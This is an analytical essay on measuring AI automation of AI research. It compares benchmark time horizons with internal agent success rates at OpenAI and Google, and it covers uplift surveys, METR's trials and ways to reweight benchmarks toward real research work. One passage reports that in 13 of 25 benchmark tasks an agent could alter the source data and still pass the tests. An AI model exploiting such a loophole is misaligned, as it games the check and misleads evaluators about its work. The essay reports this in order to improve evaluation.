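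Anthropic's corresponding figure sounds very different, since Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The two figures are compatible, because an agent can write every line of a change even if a person had to redirect it twice, and that change would count toward both percentages. A company can therefore appear more or less automated depending on which figure it publishes.

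Google's finding also suits a safety report, where a lack of acceleration is reassuring. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, sounded less cautious in a November interview, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The situation may have changed in a few weeks, or "major factor" and "no significant acceleration" may describe the same modest effect.

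### How often agents finish researchers' requests

OpenAI has published the most useful data for comparison with time horizons, and its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the method. One agent reads a session by another, estimates how long a person would have needed for the task, and judges whether the other agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain.

In November, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that agents completed 46% of tasks that take a human two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. On tasks that take four to eight hours, the completion rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers' mix of tasks changed, so part of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate.

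Two success rates are enough to estimate a rough time horizon. For the table, each rate was placed at the middle of its band on a log scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), and METR's logistic curve was drawn through the two points.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

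The 50% row is fairly close to the data. The 80% row is extrapolated to tasks much shorter than any in the two bands, so a small change in the curve's slope would change it a lot. The pattern still makes sense. Agents got much better at long tasks, while their reliability on short ones, as far as the curve can show, barely improved.

Agents' ability also varies by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a model after training. Benchmarks made up mostly of self-contained coding could easily miss this weakness, since writing difficult code inside a large existing system is a different job. Few benchmarks test whether agents can monitor training runs, either.

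OpenAI has a stake in these numbers because it sells the agents and had publicly set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, which it then announced it had met. To its credit, it also reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

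### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared these internal records with benchmark results in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam calculated that horizons based on benchmarks, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Both companies therefore look far less automated than the usual charts suggest.

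Naam also puts the best benchmark horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons must then be about 12 and 9 minutes. The curve above gives 16 minutes for OpenAI in October, so his arithmetic seems reasonable. If his main comparison uses the same internal horizons, the matching benchmark horizons are between six and seven hours.

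The two sides of the comparison are quite different, however. Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR, and any error in converting those scores into time horizons also affects the ratio.

The human times probably matter more. METR's are outsiders' times, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, specifies. OpenAI doesn't specify whose time its classifier estimates, and it may mean an insider's. METR's contractors needed roughly 80 minutes more than its maintainers on each small issue they tried. A job that takes an insider 12 minutes would then take an outsider about 92, and the benchmark horizon would be only

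$$\frac{33 \times 12}{12 + 80} \approx 4.3$$

times as long. The same correction reduces Google's ratio from 41 to about 4.2. The 80 minutes comes from just four issues in one organisation, so these results are only illustrations, but a plausible difference in who does the task can remove most of the gap.

Adding 80 minutes removes less of the gap for longer tasks. METR puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, it is 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table, and 11 times as long even with the 80 minutes added to the table's figure. So benchmarks seem to overstate what agents complete on real requests, by a factor that could be anywhere from a few to more than ten.

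Real requests can also be impossible, such as fixing a bug that lies in someone else's software, whereas people have shown that METR's tasks can be done. Naam acknowledges this objection. If 10% of OpenAI's tasks had no solution, the success rates on the rest would be 51% and 39%, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 to 26 minutes. That correction is noticeable but can't explain a factor of 33.

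Counting only unaided successes also lowers OpenAI's figures. Real requests often leave something out, and if a researcher supplies it halfway through, the success no longer counts as unaided, whereas benchmark instructions are complete from the start. But researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI drops the uncertain cases. Both probably make agents look more successful than they would be on a random sample of research work.

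Naam also says that the gap is widening. The table supports this at 80% success, where a doubling time of 19 months is far longer than METR's 3.6. At 50% success, OpenAI's doubling time of 5 months is not very different from METR's. The benchmark trend is some guide to when agents will handle long projects with supervision, but not to when they will handle them unsupervised.

Epoch AI's experience is evidence that the gap is real. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that Epoch's staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

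### What agents do alone and what they add

An agent that fails half its tasks can still help a researcher, and one that succeeds fairly often can waste their time. Suppose a task would take a person *T* hours, and that instructing the agent and checking its work takes *c* hours. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the researcher does the task by hand if it fails. Then

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T}{c + (1-p)\,T}$$

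For a three-hour task with half an hour of checking, OpenAI's success rate in March (23%) gives a speedup of 1.07, and its rate in October (46%) gives 1.42. If checking takes an hour, the March speedup falls to 0.91, so the researcher would have been faster without the agent. The formula ignores anything useful in a failed attempt. It also ignores parallel work, which matters at OpenAI, where agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. Even so, the comparison shows why a success rate and a measure of uplift (the change in a person's speed or output) aren't interchangeable.

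Laboratories often estimate uplift by asking their staff. In a March poll with 130 respondents at Anthropic, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a real fourfold gain very unlikely. Taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if its staff could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour.

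OpenAI asked a question that is harder to answer carelessly. Of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. (This was a hypothetical trade, and nobody had to choose which colleagues would go.)

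People may exaggerate how much AI helps them because they think about speed rather than value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast at their tasks, but the median gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but hardly need it. Both figures may still be too high. METR's own employees, who knew of its earlier findings about overestimates, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may be unusually keen on AI.

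Measuring uplift by counting code avoids self-reports but requires strong assumptions. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the standard economic models he considers imply an uplift above two, though others at METR disagree.

In a simple model of this type, research output is $C^a E^{1-a}$, where *C* is coding, *E* is everything else and *a* is the share of working time spent on coding. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by $8^a$. That is 2.8 if researchers spend half their time coding and 1.7 if they spend a quarter, and it exceeds 2 only if *a* is above one third. If half of the new code is padding or would never have been worth writing by hand, the 2.8 falls to $4^{0.5} = 2$. Anthropic says the eightfold figure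 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure uplift without relying on anyone's impression. In METR's first trial, from early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks with AI took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had helped, and overestimated its effect by 40 percentage points. The models are long out of date, but this is the best direct evidence that people misjudge their own uplift.

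METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In METR (2026), a February update, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks the real time savings were probably larger.

Some developers refused to take part in METR's trial because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

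Holding back the tasks that AI speeds up most makes a trial underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 70% on the other four. The true average saving is 34%. If the developer withholds two of the 70% tasks, the trial measures 25%, and withholding all four lowers it to 10%. The bias is largest for the most enthusiastic users, whom a laboratory would most like to know about.

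There were also problems with measurement. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. For some, the quality of their work differed with and without AI. One never finished any of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, avoids task selection by giving every participant the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

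The 1.8 is therefore the gain from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6, not from using AI instead of no AI. If Opus 4.6 had already made people 1.4 times as fast on this task, the total gain with Fable 5 would be about 2.5 times. If Opus 4.6 had slowed them down, the total would be less than 1.8. The pilot also counts only human time, so it measures how much of a researcher's attention Fable 5 saves, not how soon the work is done.

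The choice of task matters even more. Speeding up a fine-tuning script is one of the seven tasks on RE-Bench and resembles Anthropic's fixed speed test, so it is the kind of work agents do best. METR's first trial used developers' real work and became impossible to repeat once those developers depended on AI. METR can repeat the pilot only because it went back to a self-contained task that a program can score.

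## Inventories of research work and how to test representativeness

METR's pilot measured uplift on a single task, speeding up a fine-tuning script. How far the result applies to research in general depends on how much of researchers' work resembles that task. To estimate that share, an evaluator needs a description of the work researchers do.

### Epoch AI's inventory

Economists who study automation usually break jobs down into tasks. Their standard source is O\*NET, a US government database of about 1,000 occupations. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that O\*NET is too coarse for AI research. The closest occupation in O\*NET is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and one of its 15 tasks, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

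Epoch drafted an inventory of the research work done at a leading AI company, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. The categories follow the research cycle, and each has an input and an output. The fourth, "Run", might start with a finished benchmark and its supporting software and end with a set of results. It covers monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service that runs finished models reliable.

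Epoch split a task whenever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. For example, Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents were much better at monitoring training runs than at complex coding for inference, so an average over the two would not accurately describe how well the agents did either one.

Epoch's staff also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At 2, a person still leads the work. At 4, AI completes most of it from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result.

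The staff compiled the list from the literature and their brainstorming, and the ratings are their opinions. Better data could come from surveying researchers about how much AI helps with each task, or from software that sorts a laboratory's internal AI usage into the same categories.

Even a complete list wouldn't show how well AI performs each task, how much time the task takes, or whether progress depends on it. Some tasks may also disappear before AI learns to do them. For example, AI systems that share information in other ways might never need to write a memo of key findings. Epoch adds that future systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and a list of human tasks would miss those.

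### What researchers told Epoch in 2024

Two years earlier, Epoch had interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each about their work (Owen, 2024, *Automation of AI R&D*). Three worked or had recently worked at large industry laboratories, and the rest came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up.

The eight participants described a loop of creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Six stressed how much depends on planning and on the choice of hypothesis, but their descriptions suggest that they spend little dedicated time on either. Coding and debugging take much more. One participant estimated that debugging, meaning everything after the code first fails, takes about 70% of coding time.

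The work also differed by role. People who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while those involved with large training runs found it a serious challenge. One of them tracked training jobs in a spreadsheet.

Owen showed the participants two evaluation tasks then under development. In one, an agent had to add sparse attention (in which each word draws on only some of the others) to a language model, then fine-tune and test it. One participant thought an agent that could do this would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". The first participant had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, so the task was much more typical of that person's work than of the other's.

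Eight interviews can't establish how much time each activity takes. Owen recommended measuring it, for instance by recording researchers' screens.

### How much time each activity takes

Good measurements of how AI researchers divide their working time between activities are still scarce. METR asked technical workers about this in a 2026 survey but hasn't analysed the answers, which may not be very reliable. The most common sign of bad data in the survey was time shares that added up to at least 150%, even using the lowest figures consistent with a person's answers.

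Some estimates cover neighbouring kinds of work. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports 34 estimates from reviewers of how long a person would need for a whole project of the kind its system automates. They averaged 37 days and ranged from 5 to 90. Machine learning modelling was estimated at 7.6 days, about a fifth of the total. Writing the paper, preparing the data and reviewing the literature were each estimated to take nearly as long or slightly longer. A benchmark limited to improving a model would cover little more than that fifth.

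An activity's measured share of working time can change severalfold depending on how the activity is defined. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites surveys in which software developers spend 11–16% of their week actively coding, and other work that puts the figure above 60% but counts debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) as coding.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. Its categories would include designing experiments, analysing results, attending meetings, prompting AI tools and checking their output. This would avoid errors in researchers' recall, but it would miss thinking done away from the computer, and researchers may well object to the surveillance.

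### A procedure for checking a task set

With an inventory and some data on time, an evaluator can compare a benchmark with real research in six steps:

1. Define the work that the benchmark should represent: whose research, in what kind of organisation, in which period, and with or without AI tools.
2. Draw a random sample of that work from usage logs, tickets (the entries in a team's list of jobs to do) or diaries.
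3. Write descriptions of the sampled work and the benchmark tasks in one format, mix them, and have raters assess each without knowing where it came from. They record the category of work, who chose the question, whether a solution is known to exist, whether a program can score the result, and features such as those in METR's messiness count.
4. Compare each category's share of the benchmark with its share of researchers' time, and then with its importance.
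5. Build a natural and a contrived version of the same problem, and give both to the same agents and to people.
6. Record benchmark scores now, and check later whether they predicted how well the models did on real projects.

The sample in step 2 is hard to get right. AI companies have the largest collections of logs. *How scientists use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studies over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists, and finds that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. But such logs leave out the work that people do without AI, which may be where agents are weakest.

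Logs are also a poor record of time worked. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) used people's messages to coding agents to estimate how many hours they had worked, and got about 7, 24 or 60 hours depending on the assumptions.

Tickets raise a different problem, because a random sample of them overrepresents short tasks relative to the time researchers spend on them. If nine tickets take ten minutes each and one takes 30 hours, the short ones make up 90% of the tickets but only about 5% of the time. The evaluator can weight each ticket by its duration, or sample time directly by contacting researchers at random moments and asking what they are doing.

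Researchers shouldn't choose which of their work goes into the sample, because developers in METR's second trial held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The sample should also include abandoned projects. Otherwise, like benchmarks, it will contain mostly problems that turned out to have solutions.

### Rating tasks and measuring coverage

Raters may recognise benchmark tasks because the instructions are unusually complete. The evaluator can measure how recognisable the tasks are by asking raters to guess whether each description came from the benchmark or from the inventory of research work. If they do much better than chance, the two sets still differ in some visible way, and the raters' reasons should help to identify it.

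A task can belong to the right category and still test only part of the work, so a description should also separate the work that the task requires from the part that the score checks. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) record each task's activity, its setting, the product that the next person needs, and what the scoring examines. In one task from the APEX-SWE benchmark, the agent writes a script to upload a table of users. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the rows with the original table. Hua and colleagues examined 25 public tasks from the same part of the benchmark and found 13 in which an agent could alter the source data and still pass.

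The simplest measure of coverage is the share of categories that contain at least one task. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to map 43 agent benchmarks to O\*NET. By their count, MLE-bench covers 8 of the 41 general work activities and all the benchmarks together cover 35. However, the tasks are concentrated in two activities, getting information and working with computers. These account for less than 5% of US employment when each occupation's workers are weighted by how important the activity is to their job.

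Counts like this also depend on which benchmarks the evaluator includes and how loosely they are matched to activities. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) mapped 452 benchmarks to O\*NET's 41 activities and found at least one benchmark for only 24 of them. "Developing Objectives and Strategies" has two, but one is the bar exam, and passing it is weak evidence that a model can set a research agenda.

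A stricter measure compares shares. If $b_k$ is category *k*'s share of the benchmark and $t_k$ its share of researchers' time, then

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_k \min(b_k, t_k)$$

The overlap is 1 when the two mixes are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common.

### Reweighting the scores

Suppose a benchmark puts 80% of its weight on optimising a given metric, work that takes up 25% of researchers' time. These figures are invented, as are the other shares and the two models' success rates.

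| Kind of work | Share of benchmark | Share of time | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising a given metric | 80% | 25% | 80% | 65% |
| Diagnosing runs and analysing results | 15% | 45% | 40% | 60% |
| Choosing and designing experiments | 5% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| **Score with benchmark weights** | | | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| **Score with time weights** | | | 47.0% | 58.3% |

The benchmark includes all three kinds of work, so simple coverage is 100%, but the overlap is only 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.45. Each score in the last two rows is a weighted average. For model A with time weights,

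$$0.25 \times 80 + 0.45 \times 40 + 0.30 \times 30 = 47$$

Model A leads Model B by 8 points on the benchmark, but Model B leads by about 11 when the weights match how researchers spend their time.

The evaluator doesn't need precise time shares to reach this conclusion. Model A is 15 points ahead of model B at optimising a metric and 20 points behind at each of the other two kinds of work. If *w* is the weight on optimisation, the models tie when 15*w* = 20(1 − *w*), or *w* ≈ 0.57. Model B would still be ahead if the true share were twice the estimated 25%.

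The success rates are a bigger source of uncertainty. If the benchmark has 100 tasks, only five involve choosing and designing experiments, and reweighting gives those five 30% of the weight. The standard error of the difference between the models is then about 12 points if their results are independent, which is slightly more than the difference. Dividing the 100 tasks in proportion to the time spent on each kind of work would reduce the standard error to about 7 points. Reweighting can show that a benchmark has the wrong mix of tasks, but the evaluator may need to write more tasks to find out which model is better.

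### Natural and contrived versions of one problem

Reweighting assumes that the benchmark's tasks are representative of their categories, and they may not be. METR (2026) makes a similar point about estimates based on O\*NET. Claude may make people five times as fast at the translations they ask it for, but not at everything O\*NET includes under the same heading.

Step 5 tests this assumption. The natural version of the optimiser problem would use real text, allow web access and have an expert judge the result, with no assurance that a better optimiser exists. The contrived version would use the made-up grammar, block web access, have a known solution and be scored by a script. Suppose that agents and people both succeed 60% of the time on the contrived version, but on the natural one agents succeed 30% of the time and people 45%. Agents would then match people on the benchmark but succeed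 only two thirds as often on the real problem.

Comparing two versions can't show which of the four departures caused the difference. Testing every combination would take 2⁴ = 16 versions. Testing each departure alone would take only five, the natural version and one for each departure, but would miss effects that appear only when departures occur together.

### Predicting later results

A benchmark that doesn't resemble research could still predict success at it, just as a blood test can predict a disease without resembling it. Step 6 is therefore the most direct test of whether a score is useful. Epoch AI has suggested choosing tasks that people regularly do in their jobs and retesting AI systems on them as the systems improve. This would gradually produce results that could be used to check a benchmark's predictions.

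Almost any benchmark would seem to pass a test of whether it predicts success, because newer models are better at most things. The evaluator should check whether the benchmark predicts success better than a model's release date or a general capability index does.

Small numbers of models make this difficult. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The models' outcomes also have to differ. In Hong's test of six models on Epoch's own work, none met the standard for an employee, so pass-or-fail results couldn't show whether a benchmark had ranked the models correctly, though graded results might.

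### When AI changes the work

Any sample of research work goes out of date, and AI makes this happen faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), which reports METR's first trial, includes labelled screen recordings from 74 issues. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time coding and looking for information, and a larger share prompting, reviewing and waiting. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), about 80% of engineers reported spending less time writing code.

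Scientists report similar shifts. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes an extreme case, a ten-day project in which agents produced all the content. The researcher spent 52.5% of about 80 hours building and running the pipeline and 10% framing the problem.

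An evaluator then has to choose between the old mix of work and the new one. In METR's example, a document takes an hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without it and one hour with it. AI makes the worker 1.67 times as fast at the tasks they used to do and 3 times as fast at the tasks they do now. Under the example's assumptions, the value of their output rises by a factor of 2.24. Using the new mix overstates the gain because it includes work that people take on only now that AI has made it faster.

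The new mix can also make AI look worse as it improves. Suppose AI takes over metric optimisation and researchers no longer spend time on it. The other two kinds of work then make up 60% and 40% of their time, and model A's score falls from 47% to 36%. A benchmark meant to track progress should therefore keep the old weights, while one meant to show what people still have to do should use the new ones.

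### Time, importance and dangerous capabilities

Time is the right weight for estimating how much time AI saves. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, the speedup is

$$\frac{1}{1 - s + s/k}$$

With *s* = 0.25, the overall speedup can never exceed 1.33 times, however fast the AI is. Someone who assumed that researchers' work had the same mix of tasks as the benchmark would use *s* = 0.8 and expect a speedup of up to 5 times.

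Time spent is a poor guide to the value of research, though. Owen's participants spent little time choosing what to study but thought that the choice could determine a project's worth. An evaluator could ask researchers, for each part of a project, how much of the project's value would be lost if a novice did that part. The answers would be subjective, so it would be sensible to try several sets of weights and check whether the ranking of the models changes. In the invented example, the ranking stays the same as long as optimisation gets less than 57% of the weight.

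A safety evaluation may need different tasks from one that measures typical performance. If every project requires someone to choose good experiments, a model that can't do this can't automate research, even if the choice takes only an hour a month. A laboratory that wants to rule out automated research can therefore skip the easier tasks and concentrate on the hardest essential ones, which an inventory would help to find.

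But tasks essential for people may not be essential for AI. An agent that runs experiments cheaply might succeed by trying many mediocre ideas. AI progress could also speed up enormously while people still chose the direction, as METR pointed out in its review of Anthropic's survey. An evaluator worried about that possibility might reasonably put 80% of a benchmark's weight on optimisation, but should then describe the score as a measure of optimisation rather than research ability.
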